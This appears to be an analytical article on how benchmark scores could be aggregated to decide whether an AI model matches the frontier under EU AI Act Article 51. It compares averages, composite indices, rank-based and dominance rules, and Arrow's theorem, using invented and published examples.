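# Combining benchmark scores to decide whether an AI model matches the frontier under the EU AI Act

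## The EU legal test and the choices it leaves open

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI products and how people use them. One chapter covers the large models on which companies build those products, and it places extra duties on providers of the most capable ones, the "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it cause harm), assess and reduce risks at Union level, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack.

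Deciding whether a model belongs in that class requires comparing it with the most advanced models, and the usual evidence of a model's capabilities is its benchmark scores. There are dozens of benchmarks, and a model that leads on one can trail on another. The Act contains no procedure for deciding whether a model with such mixed scores qualifies.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the standard case. Because nobody can list every task such a model should manage, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate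 language, or generate images or video from text. This rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that used 10^24 operations to learn to transcribe speech, and can do little else, is not general-purpose however well it transcribes. Such narrow models are therefore never compared with the frontier.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for scoring the answers. The tasks might be exam questions with an answer key, or programming problems that a computer checks by running the code. The score is often the percentage of tasks solved. It depends on the model and the test conditions, such as how many attempts the model gets and which tools it may use. The Act uses the word "benchmark" without defining it.

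### The route to classification

Article 51(1)(a) sets out one of two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk: it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act as of 30 July 2026, shows no change to that wording. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those which "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models in the general-purpose category.

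Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will be met. Unlike benchmark scores, training compute is easy to estimate before training starts. But it is only a proxy, and Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, describes it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

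Under point (b) of Article 51(1), the second route to classification, the Commission can designate a model by individual decision if the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a). It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII sets out the criteria for that decision. SpringLex's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) lists the first three as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute. Others concern the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy, its tools and its number of users. The Annex also includes benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, again without listing specific ones. The Commission must take the criteria into account, but the Annex gives them no weights, so designation depends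 on overall judgement. A provider can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after designation and must give new reasons.

A model that matches the frontier joins the class as soon as it does so, whatever its compute, because point (a) has no compute condition. But the European Commission treats the compute threshold, along with a related one for companies that modify a model already in the class, as the only trigger for notification until a delegated act adds another. On that reading, a model that reached frontier scores with 9 × 10^24 operations would be in the class, and its provider would not have to report it. The Commission could still designate the model once it noticed.

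Article 51(3) could close the gap. It directs the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds in Article 51 and "to supplement benchmarks and indicators" when technological change makes this necessary. Delegated acts are binding rules that the Commission makes under a power the legislature has given it. The drafting is loose. The Article refers to thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, but the only number in either is 10^25, and there is no initial set of benchmarks to supplement. Under Recital 173, in the Council of the European Union's text of the Act, the Commission should consult experts while it prepares such acts.

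Recital 111 comes closest to a quality standard for the thresholds, tools and benchmarks the Commission chooses. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 111*, those used to assess high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". A recital guides interpretation but imposes no duty by itself. Even as guidance, this one is demanding, because a test that predicts one of these three things well may predict another poorly. A broad set of school and university exams might predict generality well but risk poorly, while a test of skill in breaking into computer networks might do the opposite.

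### The position in 2026

Parliament and the Council amended the Act in the summer of 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation mainly postpones duties for high-risk AI systems, prohibits systems that generate non-consensual intimate images and reduces paperwork for smaller firms. It entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and left Article 51, Article 52 and Annex XIII unchanged. The Commission also keeps its power to adopt delegated acts under Article 51(3), which lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also block an individual act within three months of receiving it, and can extend that period by another three months.

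The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can therefore now enforce duties that rest on a capability comparison. At the end of July 2026, the Article containing that comparison had no benchmark list, no weights and no cut-off other than the compute figure. The July texts would not include a delegated act adopted in the autumn, and even a marked-up copy of the Act might not show one that supplemented Article 51 without amending its text. Readers who rely on this point can check the Official Journal for an act under Article 51(3).

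The Commission's July 2025 guidelines are the main official guidance on the comparison. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish and maintain a list of systemic-risk models. Outsiders could test a scoring rule against this list, though a model may be on it because of its compute rather than a comparison of scores.

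### Benchmark scores as evidence against the presumption

Providers can already use benchmarks to contest a model's classification. A provider that notifies the Commission may argue under Article 52(2) that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite meeting the requirement. The guidelines allow it to do so by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning it falls short of the most advanced models. Safety measures don't support this argument, because in the Commission's view a model with strong safeguards is still a model with systemic risk. The provider can instead use the safeguards to meet the duties that follow from classification.

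The provider should submit whatever it knows at the time of notification about the capabilities the model has or will have, "including in the form of actual or forecasted benchmark results". Forecasts have to count because notification may come before training ends, when there is no finished model to test. The guidelines mention that forecasts can be based on scaling analyses, which extrapolate from how performance has grown with compute. The Commission also strongly advises providers to send any other information relevant to capability, such as the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the training techniques, the tools the model will use and the length of text it can take in.

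The provider carries the burden of proof, and its arguments must meet a high standard by "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The Commission will weigh the benchmark scores together with the compute, including how far the compute exceeds 10^25. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the arguments. Even after the Commission accepts them, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

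The passages on rebuttal name no benchmarks, set no minimum number of them, and give no method for comparing the candidate's scores with those of other models. They do make clear that the Commission regards the frontier as a level of capability that changes as models improve. The Commission will judge whether the model is "amongst the most advanced models at the time of notification", which suggests a leading group rather than a single top model.

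The word "manifestly" probably makes the outcome of close cases depend on compute, even under one agreed scoring rule. If a model's scores fall slightly short of the frontier and its compute is above 10^25, its provider will have trouble rebutting the presumption. A model with the same scores but compute below 10^25 would stay outside the class unless the Commission took the initiative to include it.

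### What "match or exceed" leaves undecided

The Act does not settle what the plural "capabilities" in its definition means. It could mean every capability that matters, so that a model weak at one of them fails the test. It could also mean the general level across all of them, or any one capability serious enough to cause harm at scale. The last reading has some support, because Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities and one dangerous skill can be enough for a catastrophe. However, Recital 111 puts generality first, which favours a broad comparison.

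The word "models" raises a similar problem on the other side of the comparison. The candidate might have to match the single best model, the weakest member of a leading group, or the best score that any model has achieved on each benchmark. The last test can be harder than matching any real model, since the top scores may belong to models from different companies. The group reading fits the Commission's "amongst" best, but it is partly circular, because identifying the leading group requires the same missing rule for ranking models.

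The legal test also leaves open what "match" means. Scores are noisy, so a model that would answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind correctly will typically score four or five points above or below that on a test of 100 such questions. If matching means an equal or higher score, chance will decide some cases, but if it means a score within some margin, someone has to choose the margin.

The word "recorded" is vague in practice because developers often test their own models under their own conditions, so two published scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. But the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release, which probably keeps a laboratory's unreleased prototypes out of the reference group.

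### How wide a net the drafters expected

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice wrote it "assuming only about 5-15 providers" would have systemic-risk duties, which gives a rough idea of how many companies the test was meant to catch. They made this assumption because the Act's definition refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. The Commission published the Code, which providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply, in July 2025. The experts' statement was issued alongside it, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it.

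The chairs doubted that the compute threshold would keep the number that low. It covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, create a quick, reliable way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on measures other than compute, such as capabilities.

The figure has no legal force, and it counts providers, each of which may have several models on the market. It is still useful for checking a scoring rule, because a rule that put 40 companies at the frontier, or only two, would be hard to reconcile with what the drafters intended.

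### The problem as a table of scores

Benchmark scores can form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. One row belongs to the candidate model *c*, whose status is in question, and another to the reference model *r*, whose results set the level to reach. An aggregation rule *f* turns a row of scores into one number. The candidate has reached frontier parity (shorthand, not a term of the Act) when *f*(*c*) ≥ *f*(*r*). The small table below uses invented percentages.

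| Model | Coding | Science | Long documents | Plain average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate | 80 | 60 | 71 | 70.3 |
| Reference A | 70 | 75 | 70 | 71.7 |
| Reference B | 60 | 70 | 78 | 69.3 |

Several rules for combining scores are consistent with Article 3(64), but they can give different results. By plain average, the candidate falls short of A but not of B, so the result depends on which model is the reference. If the reference is A, the candidate passes when coding counts double, by 72.8 to 71.3. It also passes if it must match A on any two of the three benchmarks, but fails if it must match A on all three, because of its science score.

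Anyone who builds such a rule makes five choices, in roughly this order. The first is which benchmarks to use, which determines what the rule can measure. The second is how to scale the scores, since a percentage and a rating in the thousands need a common scale before they can be added. The third is how much weight to give each benchmark; equal weights are also a choice. The fourth is how to combine the scaled and weighted scores, including whether to allow compensation, where a high score on one benchmark makes up for a low score on another. The fifth is the cut-off, the value at which the verdict changes. In the formula above it is *f*(*r*), but a regulator could subtract a margin for noise or set it at a fraction of the reference's result.

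The main families of rules differ mostly in the combination:

- An average adds the scores and divides by their number, with full compensation.
- A composite index rescales and weights the scores first, then combines them into a single number.
- A dominance rule finds parity only if the candidate scores at least as high as the reference on every benchmark.
- A counting rule finds parity if the candidate reaches the required level on at least *k* of *n* benchmarks.
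- A latent-ability method treats the scores as noisy signs of one underlying ability, estimates that ability for each model and compares the estimates.

All of them fit the formula with small adjustments. For dominance, *f* is the lowest value, across the benchmarks, of a model's score minus the reference's. The reference gets 0, and the candidate passes if it gets 0 or more. For counting, *f* is the number of benchmarks on which a model reaches the reference's score. The reference gets *n*, so the cut-off has to be lowered from *n* to *k*, and somebody has to justify *k*. A scoring method commissioned for the European Commission and proposed in 2025 is one attempt to make these choices for the AI Act.

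Unlike the invented table, real tables have many empty cells, because developers report results on different benchmarks. A candidate that is still in training may have only forecast scores. A usable rule has to produce a result anyway, or at least make clear when it cannot. The yardstick of 5 to 15 providers helps most with setting the cut-off, since anyone can apply a rule to a table of current models and count the providers above the cut-off.

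## Averages and composite indices: what scaling and weighting do to a comparison

The most familiar aggregation rules average a model's scores, and different ways of averaging can rank the same models differently. The table below applies five of them to the invented models from the previous section. The candidate scored 80 on coding, 60 on science and 71 on long documents. On the same benchmarks, reference A scored 70, 75 and 70, and reference B scored 60, 70 and 78. In the formulas, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are a model's scores on *n* benchmarks.

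| Rule | Formula | Candidate | Reference A | Reference B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n* | 70.3 | 71.7 | 69.3 |
| Weighted mean, coding counted double | *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where the weights sum to 1 | 72.8 | 71.3 | 67.0 |
| Geometric mean | (*x*₁ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | 69.9 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| Mean standardised score | average of (*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) / *s*ᵢ | −0.22 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
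| Mean rank (lower is better) | average of *r*ᵢ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Here *m*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all three models' scores on benchmark *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the model's rank on that benchmark. Reference B comes last on the plain average and first on standardised scores. All three models tie on mean rank.

The arithmetic mean suits the reading of Article 3(64) in which "capabilities" means the general level across tasks. It treats a percentage point as equal on every benchmark. A weighted mean sets the relative value of points explicitly, so if coding counts double, one point of coding makes up for two points of science. The geometric mean also measures a general level, but changes offset each other in proportion to the scores, so a model that loses 10% of its score on one benchmark needs to gain about 11% on another. A model therefore needs fairly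 even scores across benchmarks to match the reference under this rule.

With standardised scores, a candidate matches the reference if it stands as far above the rest of the field. Mean rank keeps only the order, so a candidate matches if it places as high as the reference on average. Many leaderboards instead report a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models, across all benchmarks, that a model wins. Win rate puts models in the same order as mean rank and, with *m* models and no ties, equals (*m* − mean rank) / (*m* − 1).

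### How far a strength makes up for a weakness

Suppose one model scores 90 and 50 on two benchmarks and another scores 70 on both. Both have an arithmetic mean of 70, but their geometric means are 67.1 and 70. The gap between the two kinds of mean grows as a model's scores become more uneven. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote as a guide to building country rankings, compares a country with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 to one with four sixes. The sums are equal, but the geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising a one to a two increases the first country's geometric mean by 19%, while raising a six to a seven increases the second's by only 4%. The handbook presents this as an advantage of the geometric mean, because it gives countries a reason to improve where they score lowest.

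Under the AI Act, providers may instead have an incentive to score low, since classification brings duties and some would rather stay below the cut-off. A model that scores 90 on nine benchmarks and 5 on a tenth has an arithmetic mean of 81.5 but a geometric mean of 67.4. Under a geometric mean, a provider could therefore lower its result substantially by neglecting one skill, without giving up much of what makes the model useful or dangerous.

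Scores near zero lower a geometric mean the most. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculated published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 across a range of cognitive domains. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58%, but its geometric mean is close to zero because it scores very low in some domains. Averaging over a family of means that runs from the arithmetic to the harmonic, which penalizes low scores more than the geometric mean does, gives 24%. A regulator who used a geometric mean would have to decide how to treat zeros, such as a text-only model's score on an image benchmark. Replacing zeros with a small positive number makes the result depend heavily on the number chosen. For scores of 100 and 0, replacing the 0 with 1 gives a geometric mean of 10, and replacing it with 0.01 gives 1.

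The rule at the far end of this family ranks models by their lowest score alone, so high scores on other tests cannot compensate for a low one. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores lose validity, compares this rule with the mean on HELM, Stanford University's public evaluation suite. For 54 models on ten tests, the top five under one rule has no model in common with the top five under the other. On a newer HELM leaderboard with 22 models and five benchmarks, four of the top five by mean stay in the top five by lowest score. The fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, falls to 12th because it scored only 0.28 on a test of hard mathematics. If the cut-off were the top five, whether it matched the frontier would depend on how much compensation the rule allowed.

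The same choice comes up in measuring risk. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) varied the wording and setting of safety tests. Scoring each item by its worst result instead of its average lowered 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Equal gains in percentage scores need not mean equal progress, even though percentages look like a common scale. Going from 98% to 99% and going from 50% to 51% both add one percentage point, but the first halves the number of errors, while the second removes one error in fifty. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, the first gain is therefore 17.6 times larger (0.703 compared with 0.040).

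The choice of scale can decide whether a model matches the frontier. If the candidate scores 99% and 50% on two benchmarks and the reference model scores 98% and 52%, the candidate falls short on average percentage (74.5 to 75) but passes on mean log-odds (2.30 to 1.99). A model that gets each step of a task right 98% of the time finishes 100 independent steps without error 13% of the time, compared with 37% for a model at 99%, which suggests that the last few points matter a great deal. But some of the last few questions on a benchmark may have wrong answer keys, and log-odds magnify any noise from those questions.

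The choice of zero point also affects the comparison. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options scores about 25%, so it is common to rescale the results so that 25 becomes 0 and 100 stays 100. If the second benchmark in the earlier example is such a test, the 50 becomes 33.3 and the 70 becomes 60. The arithmetic means, which were tied at 70, become 61.7 and 65, and the gap between the geometric means widens from 3 points to 10.

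Ratings computed from head-to-head votes have no natural zero, so a percentage cut-off depends on where the scale happens to start. If the cut-off is 90% of the reference model's rating, a candidate rated 1,400 passes against a reference rated 1,500, with 93%. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating doesn't change who beats whom, but the candidate then fails, with 80%. The OECD handbook makes the same point with an invented index of temperature and humidity, where a country's result rises slightly from one year to the next if temperature is in Celsius and falls slightly if it is in Fahrenheit.

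Two popular methods, standardising and min-max scaling, set each benchmark's scale from the scores of the models being compared. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score on a benchmark and divides by the range, so the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. Both methods make unlike scores comparable, but they also change how much each benchmark counts.

### Stated weights and effective weights

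Standardising moves reference B from last place to first because dividing by the spread gives more weight to the benchmark on which the models differ least. The three models' scores on long documents lie within 8 points of each other, while their coding scores span 20. B's 5-point lead over the mean on long documents therefore comes to 1.40 standard deviations, while the candidate's 10-point lead over the mean on coding comes to 1.22.

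Standardising scores is awkward for benchmarks that nearly every strong model has mastered. If the leading models score around 95% on a test of 500 questions, sampling error alone moves each score by about one point. When the spread between the models is also about one point, much of it is probably chance, yet standardising gives it the same weight as a ten-point spread on a harder test. In a plain average, the benchmarks with the widest spread dominate instead. One can defend this because a test on which all models do equally well is little help in identifying which is ahead. But the spread also depends on how hard the designers happened to make the questions.

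Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administration to count equally, and so weights each by one third. In their first case the three measures are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 against 1 for each of the others. The squared correlation with the final index is then 0.778 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others, a ratio of 49 to 1. In the second case the dean standardises all three measures first, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. The squared correlation is then 0.227 for publications and 0.657 for each of the others, so researchers could fairly complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as their work.

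A benchmark's effective weight is the covariance of its weighted score with the composite, divided by the composite's variance. Effective weights sum to 1, like stated ones, but they can be negative. Under the plain average in the invented table, long documents have a stated weight of one third and an effective weight of about −1.1, because B scores highest there and lowest overall. Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure that can't be negative, which is the fraction by which the composite's variance would fall, on average, if one could hold the benchmark's score fixed.

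They applied this measure to six published indices. The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four components weights from 11% to 33%, yet all four had roughly equal importance, between 78% and 84%, because they were so closely correlated. In such cases, they write, the weights are "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had equal weights, but fixing one would have removed 67% of the index's variance and fixing the other only 9%. For four of the five indices they tested, no set of positive weights could give the components the importance that the designers had stated.

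If a regulator weights five coding tests and one biology test equally, coding gets five sixths of the weight, and a skill that all five coding tests measure counts five times. The OECD handbook calls this double counting and discusses giving correlated indicators less weight. Weights from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, can do the opposite, because they tend to favour correlated benchmarks. The handbook also warns against relying on correlation alone. In one index, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they measure different things. Similarly, scores on two benchmarks might be correlated across today's models because companies train for both, but the next model might do well on only one.

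Changing the weights affects some rankings more than others. The handbook applies five weighting methods to a technology index of 23 countries. Finland comes first under all five, while Norway ranges from 5th to 16th. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) uses a composite to measure how readily language models change register when prompted. The same four models led under every composite rule it tried, but which of them came first depended on the weights. The choice of rule hardly affected the ranking in *FinTrace* (2026), which tests 13 models on financial tasks with nine metrics. Replacing the mean with the median, or giving its two families of metrics equal weight, left the top five unchanged and gave a rank correlation of 0.974. With 13 models, that corresponds to one pair out of 78 changing places.

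Stability at the top of the ranking helps with a yes-or-no finding only if the cut-off falls in a wide gap between models, because the ranking moves most where models are crowded together.

### When other models change the verdict

Suppose model P beats model Q on two benchmarks and loses on a third. P's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, which sum to 4, and Q's are 2, 2 and 1, which sum to 5, so P leads with the lower total. Then two more models, R and S, join the comparison. Both score below P and Q on the first two benchmarks, and between Q and P on the third. P's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, which sum to 6. Q's total is still 5, so Q now leads.

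Neither P nor Q has changed, but if P is the candidate and Q the reference, P has lost frontier parity because two other companies released models that are good at one thing. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(64), which compares a model only with the most advanced ones. A provider could also influence the result by releasing specialised models of its own.

Scaling methods that depend on which models are compared have the same weakness. Under min-max scaling, the candidate in the invented table averages 0.38 and reference A averages 0.50. Adding a fourth model with scores of 60, 40 and 70, last or joint last on every benchmark, widens the range on science and so shrinks the candidate's scaled deficit there. The candidate's average rises to 0.57, overtaking A's, which stays at 0.50.

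Removing a model can change the ranking just as much. The OECD handbook gives an example from the mathematician Peter Fishburn in which seven indicators each rank four countries. The countries earn points for their place on each indicator, and their totals are 13, 12, 11 and 6. Removing the country with 6 points reverses the order of the other three.

Ranks also turn tiny score differences into full places. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated the sampling noise on 14 benchmark leaderboards and found several models in the leading tier on 12 of them. The top score also tends to overstate the model's ability, because a model that comes first has usually had some luck. The estimated excess was more than one percentage point on seven of the benchmarks. This excess also affects averages of raw scores if the reference is made up of the best result recorded on each benchmark.

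### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that problems of this kind are unavoidable when a rule uses only rankings. He was writing about voting, but benchmarks can take the place of voters and models the place of candidates. With at least three models and at least two benchmarks, no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
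- It produces a coherent overall order. If P is at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- If every benchmark puts P above Q, the overall order does too.
- No single benchmark is a dictator, meaning that the overall order always follows it whenever it puts one model above another.
- The overall order of P and Q depends only on how each benchmark orders those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

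Mean rank fails the last condition, as the example of R and S showed. Comparing models two at a time, and ranking the one that wins on more benchmarks higher, meets that condition, but the results can form a cycle. In the invented table, the candidate beats A on coding and long documents, A beats B on coding and science, and B beats the candidate on science and long documents.

A regulator may only need to know whether the candidate matches one reference model, and majority comparison can determine that without a full ranking. But because majority comparisons can be circular, the result can depend on which reference is chosen. The candidate may match model A, and A may match model B, even though the candidate does not match B. Someone would then have to decide which comparison counts.

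*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looks for both problems in HELM's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. When models were ranked by accuracy, speed and length of output, adding a single model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects. In world history, adding a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15 models already on the list moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. A search over sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics found that majority comparison produced circles in 51 subjects.

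These figures probably overstate the problem for capability benchmarks, because faster models are often less accurate, whereas models that are good at science are usually good at coding too. Arrow's first condition requires a rule to handle every combination of rankings, but real benchmarks produce only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority comparison gives a coherent order if, for example, the models can be lined up so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. That held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they checked, or about 41%.

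### Diversity and stability in real benchmarks

Arrow's theorem shows that any rule based on ranks must fail somewhere, but not how badly or how often. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured this on seven collections of tasks scored by averages and eleven scored by win rates. Their measure of diversity is 0 if all the tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings disagree as much as random ones. They then looked for changes that should not affect the overall ranking but disturb it as much as possible.

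For the collections that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This pulls every model's score on the task towards the guessing rate. The models stay in the same order on that task, but the gaps between them shrink, which has the same effect on the average as giving the task less weight. For the collections that use win rates, they first ranked only the top 20% of models, then added whichever of the remaining models would change that order most.

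More diverse collections were less stable. Among those that average scores, the correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that could change order was 0.96. OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six quite different tasks, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of the pairs among its top 100 models could change order. GLUE, a set of nine similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and only 11% of pairs could change order. Even so, one model on GLUE could move by 72% of the length of the ranking.

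An algorithm searched for these worst cases, and it could randomise 99% or more of a task's answers, which practically deletes the task. A milder setting, which keeps at least half the answers intact, is closer to a real dispute. It amounts to two experts accepting the same benchmarks but disagreeing about their relative weights by at most a factor of two. On OpenLLM, this setting still reversed the order of 13% of model pairs and moved one model by 45% of the table.

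The link was weaker for win rates, with a correlation of 0.61. In more than half of those collections, adding other models could move a top model by at least half the length of the list. But seven of the eleven collections test only 26 image generators each, so the top 20% is five models and half the length of the list is two places.

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, benchmarks should predict generality, so the set should be varied. The more varied the set, the more the result depends on the weights, and providers near the cut-off will have reason to dispute those weights.

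Win rates are fairly hard to manipulate by training for a few benchmarks, an advantage that this study did not test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compared ranking rules by how many datasets a model would need to improve on before it rose in the ranking, and mean win rate generally required the most. A huge gain on one test can lift an average, but in a win rate it counts for no more than beating every other model on that test. It is easier to disturb win rates by changing which other models are on the list.

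### What a common scale escapes

Arrow's theorem does not cover rules that average scores, because these rules use the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. If a regulator fixes the scale and the weights in advance, the comparison of P and Q depends only on their own scores, so adding new models cannot change it. This works for raw percentages and log-odds, and also for standardised and min-max scores if the means, spreads and ranges come from a frozen set of models. The OECD handbook describes a similar method for tracking countries over time, which takes the scale from a base year. Later scores can then go above 1 on a min-max scale, which is not a drawback when the frontier keeps moving.

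Averaging scores requires treating a point on one benchmark as comparable with a point on another. Economists have long argued over whether different people's welfare can be added up in the same way. Zhang and Hardt note that even when two tasks have similar scales, progress may be easier on one of them, so the average gives more credit for the easier improvement. Their results on reweighting also concern averaged scores, so a common scale does not remove that instability.

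The regulator also cannot keep the scale fixed for long. Once the leading models all score close to 100% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, and the regulator has to replace it. The new benchmark will have a different scale, spread of scores and correlations with the other tests, so models near the cut-off may change status even if their capabilities have not changed.

The handbook treats weights as value judgements and recommends testing how much an index's results depend on them. It also says that neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean is suitable if a gain in one dimension cannot make up for a loss in another, because both allow some compensation. For the AI Act, both means would therefore be unsuitable under any reading of "capabilities" other than the general level of capability.

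## Matching on every benchmark, or on enough of them

If a rule doesn't let a high score on one benchmark make up for a low score on another, it has to check each benchmark separately. Such rules rest on Pareto dominance, where one model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every benchmark and higher on at least one. Regulators can build two tests from this idea, and they are easy to confuse. A candidate passes the first test if it matches the reference model on every benchmark. It passes the second, and counts as frontier, if no model dominates it.

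The two tests give very different results on the invented table from earlier. If A is the reference, neither the candidate nor B matches it on every benchmark, because both trail it on science. But all three models are undominated, because the candidate leads on coding, A on science and B on long documents.

Requiring a model to match on every benchmark fits the reading of Article 3(64) in which "capabilities" means every capability that matters. Requiring only that it be undominated is harder to defend as a reading of "match or exceed", because a model with the sole top score on one benchmark is undominated however poor its other scores are. A small language model tuned for Estonian translation could qualify by scoring highest on a translation benchmark, even if it trailed the leaders by 40 points on coding and science.

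### The effect of adding benchmarks

Each new benchmark adds a condition for matching the reference, so the group of matching models can shrink but never grow. The undominated group usually grows, because each new benchmark gives a weaker model another chance to beat a stronger one. An undominated model can lose that status only if another model has exactly the same scores on all the earlier benchmarks and a higher score on the new one.

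Suppose there are 20 models whose scores on different benchmarks are unrelated and never tie, and a regulator picks one at random as the reference.

| Number of benchmarks | Other models expected to match the reference on all of them | Models expected to be undominated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.75 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 19.7 |

Real benchmark scores are correlated, so both groups change more slowly than this. Still, neither test has a cut-off that a regulator could adjust to get closer to the 5 to 15 providers the drafters expected. The number of benchmarks largely determines how many models pass, and people usually choose that number for other reasons.

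### Matching under every set of weights

Requiring a match on every benchmark has a large advantage because nobody has to agree on weights. A candidate scores at least as high as the reference on every benchmark exactly when its weighted mean is at least as high under every set of non-negative weights.

To prove this, let *d*ᵢ be the candidate's score on benchmark *i* minus the reference's. The gap between their weighted means is then *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

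- If every *d*ᵢ is zero or more, every term in the sum is zero or more, so the candidate's weighted mean is at least as high whatever the weights.
- If some *d*ᵢ is negative, put all the weight on that benchmark. The gap equals *d*ᵢ, so the candidate falls short under at least one set of weights.

Requiring every weight to be above zero rules out putting all the weight on one benchmark, which nobody would propose anyway, but it doesn't change the result. A candidate that trails on one benchmark still falls behind overall if that benchmark's weight is close enough to 1.

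A regulator could instead limit the weights to a plausible range. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) sets up comparisons this way, with a "weight family" of all the weightings that users may request. Suppose each of three benchmarks must get at least 20% of the weight, and the candidate leads the reference by 8 and 5 points on two of them and trails by 2 on the third. The candidate's worst case puts 60% of the weight on the third benchmark and 20% on each of the others, and even then the candidate leads by 1.4 points. It therefore passes under every permitted weighting, even though it does not match the reference on every benchmark. Experts who disagree about the weights within that range would all reach the same verdict. Against reference A, the candidate from the invented table passes under some permitted weightings and fails under others, so those experts could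 reach different verdicts.

Being undominated guarantees much less. Suppose model A scores 100 and 0 on two benchmarks, model B scores 0 and 100, and model C scores 45 on both. Neither A nor B dominates C, yet C never has the highest weighted mean, because its mean is always 45 and either A or B always gets at least 50.

### Requiring a match on some of the benchmarks

A counting rule requires a model to match the frontier on at least *k* of *n* benchmarks. The model must match on all of them if *k* = *n*, while any one is enough if *k* = 1. Values in between allow limited compensation, since a match on one benchmark can replace a miss on another, but the size of the lead or deficit makes no difference.

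Ignoring the size of score differences prevents one very high score from deciding the result, but it can also hide a large weakness. In the formal logic results that Gordienko and colleagues took from HELM, GPT-3.5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on two of three metrics because it answers faster and more briefly. It therefore passes a two-of-three rule, even though its accuracy is 40% and GPT-4's is 65%. Nobody would use response time to measure capability under the AI Act, but a weaker model could pass in the same way by matching the frontier on several easy benchmarks while falling far behind on a hard one.

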